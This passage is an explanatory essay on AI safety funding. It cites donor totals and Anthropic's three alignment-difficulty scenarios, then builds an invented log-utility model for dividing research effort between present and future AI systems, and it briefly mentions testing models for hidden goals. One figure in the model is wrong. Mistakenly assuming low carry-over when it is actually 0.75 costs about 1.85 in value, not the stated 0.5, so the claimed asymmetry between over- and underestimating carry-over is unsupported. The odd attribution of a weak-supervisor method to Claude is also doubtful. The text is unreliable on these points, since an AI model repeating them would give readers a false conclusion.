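Funding is rising quickly. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, which directs other donors' money, moved over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. A total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to donate $20 million to $40 million. The sum of these figures would not be a reliable total for AI safety spending, because some funders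 support other causes and may pass money to one another. The figures also don't separate research on present systems from research on future ones.

In 2023 Anthropic said that it didn't know how hard alignment would be and would spread its research over easy, intermediate and very hard scenarios. In the easy case, existing methods such as learning from human feedback are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a great deal of scientific work can prevent it. In the very hard case, nobody can make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm.

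One advantage of dividing research by difficulty is that a single project can be useful in several scenarios. A good test for hidden goals, for example, helps researchers repair a model if repair is possible and gives them evidence for stopping if it isn't. But a list of scenarios doesn't determine how much to spend on each, and even a promised budget may never arrive, as OpenAI's superalignment team found.

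### An invented allocation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the division of effort should depend on how much work on present systems also helps with future ones. Let x be the share of effort that goes to present systems, and let t be the fraction of that effort that carries over to future ones. The total effort that benefits future systems is then (1 − x) + t·x, where 1 − x is the effort aimed at them directly and t·x is the part that carries over.

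Suppose each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, as in Cotton-Barratt's calculation about timing, and that a planner cares three times as much about future systems as about present ones. The total value is

V = ln(x) + 3·ln(1 − x + t·x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best x is the point where moving a little more effort to present systems gains exactly as much as it loses:

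1/x = 3(1 − t)/(1 − (1 − t)x).

Solving this gives x = 1/(4(1 − t)), up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

| Carry-over, t | Best share for present systems, x | Effort that helps future systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 75% |

The planner puts a quarter of the effort into present systems if there is no carry-over, as the three-to-one weighting would suggest, and all of it if the carry-over is 0.75. Future systems get the same amount of help either way, because carry-over replaces the direct effort. So two people who care equally about superintelligence can choose very different budgets if only one of them expects methods to carry over.

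If future systems matter w times as much as present ones, and t is the carry-over from work on present systems to future ones, the best share of effort for present systems is 1/((1 + w)(1 − t)). This share reaches 100 per cent when t is w/(1 + w), so the more a person cares about future systems, the higher the carry-over must be before it makes sense to give up direct work on them. Someone who cares ten times as much about future systems would need a carry-over of about 0.91.

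Overestimating t can reduce V more than underestimating it. Suppose the planner believes t is 0.75 and puts all effort into present systems, but t is 0.25. V is then about 2.2 below the best possible. The opposite mistake, believing t is 0.25 when it is 0.75, leaves V only about 0.5 below the best possible. A planner who thinks the two values equally likely should therefore put about 46 per cent of effort into present systems, rather than the 50 per cent that would be right if t were known to be 0.5.

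The model treats t as a single number, but it varies widely between projects. Learning from human preferences carried over from simulated robots to chatbots, while one of the methods Claude developed for weak supervisors failed on a larger model. A planner would do better to estimate t for each project than to set one share for the whole field. The model also includes only the benefits of present-day research for future systems, although a theory developed for future AI might improve existing models too.

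The model also leaves out timing. Work that arrives after the system it was meant for has no value, however well it would have carried over. Total effort is fixed in the model, although a successful project on present systems might attract new people and money. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research makes AI more capable and shortens the time left. And people can't switch freely between the two kinds of research, since a mathematician who works on logical uncertainty might be a mediocre tester of chatbots.

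x describes the whole field, not any one person's choice. Suppose t is 0.5, so that the best share is 50 per cent, but researchers already spend 90 per cent of their effort on present systems. Moving a little effort to future systems would then gain about two and a half times as much as it lost. A new donor should therefore give only to work on future systems, even if they agree that the field should divide its effort equally.
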